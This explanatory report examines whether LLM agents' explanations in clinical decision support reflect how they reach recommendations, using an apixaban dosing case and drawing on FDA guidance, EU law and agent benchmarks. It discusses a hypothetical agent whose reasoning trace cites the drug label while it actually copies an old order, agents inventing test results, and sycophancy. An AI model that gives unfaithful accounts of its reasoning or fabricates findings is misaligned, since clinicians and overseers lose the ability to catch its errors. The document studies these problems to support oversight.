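# Explainability of LLM agents in clinical decision support

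## What a clinical LLM agent does and what it offers as an explanation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient before a decision is made. The oldest systems use rules written by experts, and show an alert or a dose when a patient's data meet a rule's condition. Later systems used statistical models trained on past records to produce a risk score or a probable diagnosis. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) traces this history up to agents, which plan a series of steps, carry them out with tools, check the results and retain context from one step to the next. The article is a viewpoint and reports no trial, but it includes a fairly realistic example task, "optimize anticoagulation for this patient", for which an agent would retrieve guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, look for drug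 interactions and recommend monitoring.

The agents in this report run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most current LLMs use an architecture called the Transformer. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), the network represents each token as a weighted sum over the tokens in the sequence, and it computes new weights for each text. A creatinine value in the chart, a sentence from a guideline and a remark the model generated earlier can therefore all influence the same next word, and the output doesn't show which of them did.

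An LLM agent is a language model that works in several steps, choosing tool calls and using their results before it answers. A run is one complete execution on one case, from request to recommendation. Tools matter in medicine because much of the work is exact calculation. The narrative review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) reports an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut incorrect responses from 88% to 16% for agents built on LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for those built on GPT models. Agents can also manage whole diagnostic work-ups. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues ran an agent called MIRA-v2 on the records of 546 emergency admissions, where it could request examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. Tested with three different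 LLMs, MIRA-v2 reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.1% to 91.7% of cases, with a median time of 92 to 100 seconds per case.

### The apixaban case

A doctor asks an LLM agent for a dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant, for an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form and cause a stroke. The agent reads the patient's age, weight and diagnosis from the chart. It then queries the laboratory system for the latest serum creatinine, a blood measure that rises as kidney function falls, and gets a result of 1.6 mg/dL. Finally, it retrieves the drug's US label and recommends 2.5 mg twice daily.

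That label is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025. Its recommended dose for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily, or 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. The patient has all three, so the recommendation is correct on these facts.

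It is correct only if certain other facts hold, and a short explanation could easily omit them. The fibrillation has to be nonvalvular. The same label has no such reduction for a patient who takes apixaban to treat a clot in the leg or lung, who starts on 10 mg twice daily for a week and then takes 5 mg twice daily. The medication list also matters because ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir raise the level of apixaban in the blood. A patient on 5 mg who needs one of these drugs should have the dose halved, and a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination.

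A rule-based program could do the core of this job in a few lines of code, and its answer would be easy to explain because a reviewer could read the lines that produced the dose. An LLM agent's "2.5 mg" comes from a network with billions of parameters, and the explanation the doctor reads is a further output of that network, or of other software around it, rather than the computation that produced the dose.

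### Three kinds of explanation for one dose

Singh and colleagues, cited by Atakishiyev and colleagues, list four ways to explain a single LLM output: feature attribution, natural-language explanation, chain-of-thought reasoning and grounding in retrieved data. To a clinician looking at a screen, a natural-language explanation and a chain of thought are much the same thing, a narrative, so the list reduces to three kinds of explanation: narrative, cited evidence from retrieved data, and feature attribution.

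The narrative is usually a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which the model sets out steps towards its answer. Here it might note that the patient is over 80, weighs less than 60 kg and has a creatinine above 1.5, that the label lowers the dose when two of these hold, and that the dose is therefore 2.5 mg twice daily. A clinician can compare each premise with the chart. But readers will also take the trace as an account of how the model arrived at the dose, and they have nothing to compare that account with. Bao and colleagues make the same complaint about LLM agents in general, noting that the transcript shows what the agent did but the agent's explanation may omit the findings that led to a particular decision.

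Cited evidence links the recommendation, or each statement in it, to a source, such as the dosing section of the label or the laboratory entry for creatinine. Citation support means that the source contains what the agent attached to it, which anyone with access to the source can check. In the apixaban case, citation support is complete. Citation dependence means that the recommendation would have differed if the source had been absent or had different content. The apixaban criteria are public and widely reproduced, so an LLM could well have learned them in training and produced 2.5 mg without the label. A run log, the software's own record of inputs, tool calls and results, can show that the agent fetched the label, but not that the label affected the recommendation. Links to sources also do not establish how the patient's individual findings affect a decision, as Bao and colleagues point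 out about DeepRare, a diagnostic system that links its reasoning to medical sources.

An attribution gives numerical scores to input features, or to components inside the model, for their contribution to the output. An input attribution would score the age, the weight, the creatinine and every other item in the chart, perhaps as a heat map over the text. An internal attribution would identify the values inside the model on which the token "2.5" depended. Either kind makes a narrower and more exact claim than a narrative does, namely that the output is sensitive to this element, to this degree, under the method's assumptions. Fewer people can inspect an attribution than a narrative. A hospital that can rerun the agent on altered records can estimate input scores itself, but work on internal components requires the model's weights and intermediate values, which a customer who rents a proprietary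 model over the internet doesn't have. A prescriber who had the scores would still need help to read them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms for judging all three come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on how NLP researchers evaluate explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to conflate them. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, which is much like a prescriber's, they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

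An explanation can have either property even when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the agent had taken an out-of-date creatinine of 1.1 and an old weight of 64 kg from the chart and recommended 5 mg, with a trace that reported those two values. The recommendation would be wrong but the explanation would be faithful, and it would be useful because a doctor who knew the current values would see the mistake at once. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that evaluations of faithfulness must not rely on correct answers supplied by people, since an explanation method has to work for wrong outputs as well as right ones.

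Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This rules out much of what is presented as validation, such as asking a panel of physicians to rate the quality of an agent's reasons. Such ratings measure plausibility. Less obviously, user performance may also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the heat map than without it because they could tell which answers to trust, even though its account of how the model reached each answer would be false.

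The argument is persuasive within its limits but easy to overstate. Reading a trace can still be useful, because a clinician who finds a false premise has found a real fault. Even if every premise is true, however, reading the trace cannot establish that it is the reason for the dose.

Strict faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from the computation for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs. A buyer might ask whether the traces are faithful enough for anticoagulant dosing in patients near the thresholds, and expect a different answer for the differential diagnosis of a headache.

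### Changing the reason to see whether the answer changes

Since inspection will not reveal whether an explanation is faithful, the tests for faithfulness are mostly experiments. Nearly all of them assume that if a reason mattered, changing it should be able to change the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a basic form called erasure, in which the experimenter deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the least important parts and expects it to stay the same. Removing an element and rerunning is called an ablation.

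Bao and colleagues carried out a clinical ablation on Decision2Care, an agent they designed that returns a probability for every option at each step and generates no text. They withheld the results of lipase and amylase, two blood tests for inflammation of the pancreas, and repeated the diagnosis. Accuracy among the pancreatitis admissions fell by 54 percentage points, but it did not change when they withheld the imaging reports or the routine blood tests. This is good evidence that the agent's diagnoses of pancreatitis depended on those two tests, and a written explanation could not have provided it, however fluent. Because the result is an average over 52 admissions, it does not establish what drove the diagnosis in any one of them.

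Reasoning about a single patient takes more care, as the apixaban case shows. Three hypothetical agents could print the same trace about the three criteria but choose the dose differently. The first applies the label's rule, the second gives the lower dose to anyone aged 80 or over and ignores the other criteria, and the third copies the dose from an earlier order in the chart, which happens to be 2.5 mg. The table shows the twice-daily dose each agent would recommend for the actual patient and for four altered versions of that patient.

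| Age | Weight (kg) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Criteria met | Applies the label | Looks only at age | Copies the old order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 58 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 82 | 58 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 70 | 58 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 mg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 82 | 70 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 70 | 70 | 1.6 | 1 | 5 mg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |

For the actual patient, the three are indistinguishable. If the age is lowered to 70 and nothing else changes, the agent that applies the label keeps the same dose, because weight and creatinine still satisfy the rule, while the agent that looks only at age switches to 5 mg. An evaluator who altered one finding at a time and counted changes would therefore wrongly pass the age-only agent. Age is still a genuine reason for the label-following agent, but showing this requires changing two findings at once. The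 phrase "able to change" allows for this, since a reason can matter and still be redundant in a particular case. Redundancy is also a problem for attribution scores. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. A rule of the form "at least two of three" violates that assumption.

Even when a changed answer shows that a finding mattered, it does not show that the finding mattered in the way the trace describes. In this example, the agent might treat a high creatinine as a general sign of frailty and have no threshold at 1.5. Testing for the threshold would require trying values on either side of 1.5 in a patient who meets exactly one other criterion. A changed answer may also be noise, because agents vary from run to run. MIRA-v2's best measure of confidence is the agreement among five work-ups of the same case, which is informative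 only because the work-ups sometimes differ. Both the original and the altered case therefore need several runs.

The elements to alter also extend beyond clinical findings. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026), Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues at Stanford had LLM agents judge whether blood cultures were appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity but low specificity, and their performance depended on the prompt's phrasing, certain trigger terms and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. If the wording of a question changed the answer, a rationale that cited only clinical findings would be incomplete.

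### What published systems provide

*Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review from the Mayo Clinic, gives the best available count of the kinds of explanation that existing agents provide. The reviewers searched four databases on 24 November 2025, found 1,102 records, read 72 papers in full and kept nine systems. All nine provided textual explanations. Eight added retrieved evidence such as guidelines, literature or similar cases, while the ninth, ArgMed-Agents, organizes its text as a structured argument. Only two, CBM-RAG for chest X-rays and ADAM-1 for Alzheimer's disease, offered attribution to features or concepts, and in both it came from a conventional predictive component alongside the language model. In ADAM-1, for instance, the scores come from XGBoost, a decision-tree model. None of the nine studies reported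 prospective clinical deployment.

The review covers only nine systems and classifies five of them as clinical decision support. The others summarize radiology reports or serve laboratory and drug research. Collaco and colleagues also included only systems whose developers described an explicit explanation feature, so the review leaves out agents without one. Still, developers have clearly built explanations out of narrative and citation. The developers themselves reported the gains in interpretability, and the reviewers did not verify them.

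Deployment has advanced since the search. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an LLM platform at Duke University's health system that searches a patient's record in several steps and links every claim to the note or data point behind it. After a randomized trial in late 2025, Duke opened Scout across the system on 9 July 2026, and by early August 2,635 users had completed 80,465 tasks. In the trial it cut the time to complete a task by 37.6%, and a manual review of 187 of its claims found no fabricated content. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, which makes its explanations much easier to get right. A link to the laboratory entry is enough to support the claim that a patient's last creatinine was 1.6, but it would not be enough to justify a dose based on that value.

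Collaco and colleagues classify the explanations in seven of their nine systems as purely "intrinsic", and those in the other two as intrinsic with a post hoc part. They call an explanation intrinsic when the system generates it as part of its reasoning or decision-making workflow, and post hoc when it comes after inference and does not influence the decision. These definitions tie when the text appears to whether it affects the result, but the two need not go together. A trace that precedes the answer can influence it, since the model computes each new token from the text already there. That doesn't show that the trace did influence the answer, because the chart and the old order are also in that text and could have led to the same answer without it.

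The reviewers warn that reasoning traces "should not be assumed to represent causally faithful decision-making processes", and they ask for checks on whether cited evidence and tool outputs contribute to decisions. But calling the traces "intrinsic" can lead readers to assume that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed an earlier case, in which researchers called attention weights (the weights in the Transformer's sums) inherently interpretable and later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. They advised treating inherent interpretability as a claim until someone has verified it. It is safest to read "intrinsic" in the review as "produced during the run". In that sense, the trace of the agent that copies the old order is also intrinsic, provided the agent writes out the three criteria before it gives the dose.

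## Deciding what the explanation is for

An agent usually gives the same explanation for a recommendation regardless of who will read it. But a clinician, a developer, an investigator and a patient who ask why it chose 2.5 mg of apixaban need different things from the answer. Some need a faithful account of how the agent arrived at the dose, while others need only a sound argument for the dose, even if the agent arrived at it another way.

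### Four people who might ask why

A clinician about to sign the order wants to know whether the dose is right for this patient. She needs a justification she can check, made up of facts about the patient and a rule from which the dose follows. For apixaban, that means the label's rule, the three values it uses with their measurement dates, the type of fibrillation and the medication list. If all of this supports 2.5 mg, the dose is right even if the agent copied it from an old order, so for her purpose a correct and complete justification does not have to be faithful.

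That works because the label fixes the dose, but no rule fixes the order when an agent ranks the possible causes of a headache. The clinician can check every finding the agent mentions but not how much weight the agent gave it, so she has to trust part of the process. Even a clinician therefore needs the explanation to be faithful, and more so when the rules are looser.

A developer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation from the start. Suppose an agent copies the dose from old orders, but its traces all cite the label's criteria. Once the patient's weight has risen to 70 kg and the creatinine has fallen to 1.0, the copied dose is too low to protect the patient adequately against stroke. The developer will suspect the retrieval of the label or the reading of the weight, and will find nothing wrong with either. A faithful trace would have shown the copying months before, while the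 dose was still correct. Because a repair affects every later patient, the developer also needs faithful accounts of many runs.

After a patient has had a bleed or a stroke, an investigator has to reconstruct one run: which creatinine value the agent received, which version of the drug label it retrieved, what the doctor saw, and what she then did. The investigator has to rely on what the software recorded at the time, because asking the agent afterwards why it chose the dose would only produce a new output from a new run, perhaps from a newer model.

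Patients' questions are harder to classify. A patient who asks "Why do I take half of what my brother takes?" wants the clinician's justification in plainer words, and a clinician who actually reviewed the dose can give it as her own reason. But a patient may also ask what part the software played, or what would have changed the decision. Those questions are about how the decision was actually made, so a sound argument for the dose does not answer them.

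An agent's explanations could serve the prescriber very well and be useless to the team that has to repair the agent. A vendor's statement that an agent is explainable therefore means little until the vendor says what the explanations are for.

### Whether anyone needs the explanation

Some writers doubt that clinicians need explanations from AI. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer without being sure why it helps. Evidence of benefit justifies these treatments, and London argues that it can also justify using an opaque system once its developers have verified its accuracy for a specific task. A general requirement for explanations could leave patients with less accurate systems.

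In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warned against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They considered heat maps over medical images. A heat map may highlight the area of a chest X-ray that led a model to predict pneumonia, but it does not show which features of that area mattered. Clinicians have to work that out themselves, and they tend to assume that the model saw what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation, both inside and outside the developing institution, though they accepted that explanation methods can help people who develop and audit models.

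Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) took the other side in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which examines the question from technical, legal, medical, ethical and patient perspectives and argues that leaving out explainability threatens core values of medical ethics. Patients need to understand enough to give informed consent, clinicians need a way to resolve disagreements with the system, and developers need to notice when a model has learned from an artifact, such as a mark left by the equipment, rather than from the disease.

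The argument from consent seems to me the weakest of these.

Patients consent to lithium without knowing how it works, because they need to know its risks, alternatives and likely benefit, and validation studies supply that information. Error detection is a much stronger argument for explanations than consent. Knowing that an agent is right in 95% of cases does not help a doctor recognize the cases where it is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues could reply that a heat map doesn't help either, but if a trace gives the patient's weight as 64 kg, a nurse can check that by weighing the patient. A patient can also contest a decision by disputing a wrong weight in the trace, which would not be possible with only an accuracy rate.

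London's analogy also fits LLM agents less well than it fitted the systems of 2019. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, but a generative device may answer the same question differently at different times, and its supplier may update the underlying model after release, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains. A validation study covers only the version and tasks tested, so London's own condition is hard to meet for an agent that accepts almost any request.

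The argument for relying on performance came up again in 2026, in discussions of regulation. On 18 August the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to collect comments. One idea in it, quoted by Digital Health Insights, is to ask whether a device does a task at least as well as a reference clinician. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the term general "competency" but also wants evaluation to rest on demonstrated performance in defined tasks. Under either proposal, clinicians would still need to catch individual errors. Validation has to come first, because an explanation can't make up for an agent that is often wrong. A justification that clinicians can check then helps with the errors that remain.

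### What the FDA wants clinicians to be able to review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave American developers a reason to provide such a justification. Under the Act, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January to replace a version about three weeks older. Software that analyzes medical images or signals fails Criterion 1. Criterion 2 covers the medical information that the software may use, and Criterion 3 requires it to support a health professional with recommendations. Criterion 4 requires the developer to intend that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

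For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended user and patients, and the inputs the software needs, including how to obtain them and what quality they must have. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the results of clinical studies, and enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients. The output should present the relevant facts about the patient and identify what is unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values. For apixaban, the software would display the date of the creatinine measurement and warn the doctor if the chart doesn't show whether the fibrillation is nonvalvular.

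FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. One example is software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote. By the same logic, an agent that advises on reversing apixaban in a bleeding patient could not qualify, though one that sets a routine dose of the drug could. The limit is not a fixed number of hours. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that a tool predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the criterion, but that some other 24-hour predictions may pass.

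The exclusion is based on concern about automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. This bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because no prompt appeared. The agency says that urgency makes the bias worse, citing one 2004 conference paper, and it also considers how automated the software is. Experiments have since measured over-reliance on AI advice directly.

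Outputting a single dose is a problem under Criterion 3, because the FDA treats a specific treatment output as a directive rather than a recommendation. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic. The same policy would probably cover an agent that applies the apixaban label.

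### Whether Criterion 4 requires a faithful explanation

On a natural reading, Criterion 4 requires a basis that clinicians can review, not proof of what caused the output. Much of the guidance supports this reading. The sources it mentions are guidelines, published studies and patient data matched to criteria, all of which can support a recommendation whether or not they produced it. Developers may choose another approach if it enables independent review. When asked about large language models at the town hall, the FDA official said that software using one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables that review, and referred developers to the existing recommendations.

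Other passages fit this reading less well. The FDA thinks clinicians should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails Criterion 4 because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or the details of the datasets, and does not give clinicians the information they need to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Influence is causal, so a list of variables that would justify the recommendation but had no effect on it would not fit that description.

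The difference hardly matters for a rule-based program, but an LLM agent can recite the label, link to it and still copy the old order. The guidance contains no test that would catch this. Usability testing would not catch it either, because it examines whether clinicians can understand and review the basis. The FDA also has no specific recommendations on how to do usability testing. The natural reading is therefore right that the FDA does not ask developers to prove that their description is true, but it is too generous about the content, because the FDA expects the description to cover the real influences.

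The guidance is also nonbinding, although the criteria themselves are law. Software that fails a criterion can still be lawful, but it is a device, so the FDA's device requirements apply unless the agency chooses not to enforce them. A hospital told that an agent "meets Criterion 4" learns something about the agent's regulatory status, often based on the developer's own assessment, but very little about whether the agent's stated reasons are faithful. The FDA may not have examined the agent's performance either. After the August paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

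### What European law requires

In the European Union, software is not exempt from medical device law just because users can review the basis for its output. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI in such devices as high-risk, and two of its articles are relevant to explanation.

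Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require every system to have that ability. Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Like Criterion 4, these articles are meant to support informed use, and neither prescribes a test of faithfulness.

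Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and medical devices come under Annex I. A patient who receives the wrong apixaban dose therefore has no claim under Article 86 merely because a device recommended it. Annex III does list emergency triage of patients, so an agent used for that could give rise to a claim.

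The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would, if adopted, move medical devices to a part of Annex I where these articles would no longer apply to them directly, so buyers should check its progress before planning around the 2028 date.

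Data protection law already applies, and it sets the most demanding standard of the group. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

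The phrase "actually applied" comes close to a legal demand for faithfulness, and the kind of explanation the Court suggested can be tested by changing the data and running the system again. But an explanation that covered only single changes could mislead, because no single change to the apixaban patient's age, weight or creatinine alters the dose.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A dosing decision would normally fall outside that category if a doctor actually reviews the dose, but it might not if the doctor signs off on whatever the agent suggests. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Neither case concerned medicine, so it is still unclear how the Court would treat a clinical agent.

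### When the agent acts before anyone reviews

Criterion 4 assumes that a professional reads the recommendation before anything happens to the patient. Agents can also prepare orders or carry them out, and *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for this. The levels apply to a particular task and action within a workflow rather than to a whole product, so the same agent could advise on doses at one level and send appointment reminders at another. The scale might apply to apixaban as follows.

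| Level | Name | What the agent might do | What the explanation is mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the label and the latest creatinine | Checking the source |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend 2.5 mg, leaving the doctor to write the order | Checking the dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order and release it once the doctor authorizes it | Checking the dose and the order before approval |
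| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Change the dose within set limits when a new creatinine arrives | Deciding beforehand whether to delegate, and auditing afterwards |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's anticoagulation over time and adapt its plan | Auditing a process that changes |

At A2, Liu and Liu require authorization that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves a prepared order without seeing its premises has not given informed authorization. At A3, the agent may act without any such authorization at the time of the action.

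The most useful kind of explanation depends on how much clinicians delegate to the agent. At A1, the agent that copies old orders does limited harm if the doctor compares its premises with the chart. At A3, it would leave the patient on 2.5 mg after their weight and kidney function had recovered, and nobody would read its plausible justification. Before using the agent at this level, the hospital would need the evidence a developer looks for, that the dose follows current measurements across the range of patients the agent will treat. Afterwards, it would need the investigator's record. Validated performance also matters more at A3 because no clinician is there to catch the remaining errors.

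Liu and Liu suggest that hospitals record an agent's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", backed by a safety case based on evidence from the actual deployment. They also want controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when its supporting conditions fail. The article is a viewpoint and leaves open whether different assessors would give the same system the same level, but the main boundaries between levels depend on who authorizes an action and when, which a hospital can observe. The FDA's August paper instead ranks software by how directive or autonomous it is and by the consequences of an incorrect output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the line between "non-directive" and "action-directing" output is not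 self-evident, and asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

### Who answers for a generative AI device

The August paper also started a dispute over responsibility. According to Covington's summary, the FDA holds that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device even when another company supplies the foundation model, the general-purpose model the device runs on. The supplier could voluntarily file information about the model with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a filing would not authorize the model for any device use, and the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

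The FDA had received more than 500 submissions by the time comments closed on 19 October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they were divided. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks that risk assessments take account of any human reviewer between the output and the clinical action, including the reviewer's qualifications. This request concerns risk and evidence, not whether doctors should be liable for mistakes. But if regulators ask less of a device because a doctor will review its output, more depends on that review.

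The FDA can decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide, but American courts decide most claims for compensation, largely under state law. The paper sets no policy, although Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the agency's digital health center has said formal guidance is the goal.

The providers' argument is strongest where the explanation gives the clinician no way to find the error. If the screen showed a weight from two years ago with its date, a doctor who approved the dose had a fair chance to notice. If the agent copied an old order but displayed the label's criteria as its reason, the doctor had no way to discover the copying, and only the developer could have tested for it. Responsibility could reasonably depend on whether the doctor had a chance to catch the error. To establish that after an injury, both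 sides would need a record of what the agent retrieved and what the doctor saw.

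## Recording and replaying the agent's run

The agent gives the apixaban dose at the end of a run, after most of the opportunities for error have passed. By then it has chosen which parts of the chart to read, which laboratory result to request and when to stop looking. If it never opened the medication list, the final step had no information about ketoconazole, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of that step would not mention the drug.

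Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, measured how much these earlier choices can vary. They ran OpenManus, an open-source agent system, on Meta's Llama-4 model in 214 simulated consultations built from medical exam questions. The agent questioned a simulated patient, could request test results and search the web, and then gave a diagnosis. Changing its instructions, which a clinician would never see, changed how much outside material reached the diagnosis. In its original form, the agent searched the web 264 times, in 106 of the consultations. A prompt that described it as a physician's assistant raised that to 499 searches, and one that also encouraged it to use tools raised it to 2,049, in 204 consultations.

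When the agent stopped also depended partly on a preset limit on reasoning steps. In a 20-case pilot, accuracy was highest with limits of five and seven steps, and Liu and colleagues chose five because it used less computation. MedGemma, a medical model they tested without the agent software, reached the consultation limit in every case and never gave a diagnosis.

All this activity did little to improve accuracy. The version that searched most was right in 60.3% of consultations, against 51.4% for Llama-4 alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. It used about 169,000 tokens and 69 seconds per case, compared with 14,600 tokens and 32 seconds. On a separate set of 862 difficult multiple-choice questions, OpenManus scored 30.3% to Llama-4's 23.2%, a statistically significant difference, but used about 100 times the tokens. The accuracy figures are already dated because the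 models are from 2025, but the length of the runs is a more lasting problem for anyone who has to explain them.

### What the run log must hold

The table lists what a run log needs if an investigator is to reconstruct the apixaban run.

| Entry | In the apixaban run | What its absence would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Exact version, sampling settings, step limit | An update by the supplier between two patients |
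| Prompts | Standing instructions and the doctor's request, word for word | A leading question from the doctor |
| Records read | Each chart field and note opened, with its date | A weight from two years ago |
| Tool calls | The creatinine query, its arguments, and the result with units and collection time | A query for the wrong patient or period |
| Retrieved passages | The dosing text and the label's revision date | A later change to the label |
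| Messages between agents | Full text, including any summaries and their originals | A finding lost on the way |
| Memory | Whatever the agent brought in from earlier cases | A habit learned from another patient |
| Retries and errors | Failed queries and discarded answers | A first attempt that gave 5 mg |
| Human edits | What the doctor saw, changed and signed, with times | Who introduced an error |

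Memory is easy to overlook when recording a run because it comes from outside the run. *EMR* ("experience mining and reuse", 2026) describes a medical multi-agent system that writes short lessons after each case and gives them to its planning agent in later ones. Two identical patients seen a month apart could therefore get different recommendations from the same model and prompts. Dinc and Ardic want developers to log an agent's evaluations of its own performance and tie them to predefined update policies, because continuous adaptation without oversight makes behavior harder to reproduce.

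Summaries made during the run create another gap in the record. In *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025), when the conversation passes 70% of the model's context window, the system has the model summarize the longest message, and later steps work from the summary. A log needs both the original message and the summary to show what the later steps saw and what the summary left out.

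Buyers may not be able to get any of this. Liu and colleagues also tested Manus, a commercial agent system, but they could use it only through its public web interface and could record only its answers. They acknowledge that this limited their analysis of its reasoning and failures. A hospital that buys an agent on similar terms would face the same limits after a patient is injured, so it should secure access to the run log in the contract.

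### What happened, what the model says happened, and why

A complete log shows what happened, for example that the agent requested the latest creatinine at a certain time and received 1.6 mg/dL. The log also includes the reasoning trace, but the trace only records what the model wrote, which may not match the events. Neither the events nor the trace establishes why the agent chose a dose of 2.5 mg.

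Comparing events with the trace is still worthwhile because the two can disagree badly. Liu and colleagues manually checked OpenManus's text for invented content, counting answers the patient had never given and test results the agent had never requested. The original version produced 728 of these inventions across the 214 consultations, and 97.2% of consultations contained at least one. The version that used tools most still produced 461, in 95.8% of consultations. If an apixaban trace gave a creatinine of 1.6 and the log contained no laboratory query and no chart entry with that value, simple software could flag the mismatch before the doctor saw the dose.

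According to the study's abstract, safeguards filtered out 89.9% of the hallucinations, but that figure compares the original version's output with what remained in the improved one. Within any single version, the safeguards blocked 73% to 85%.

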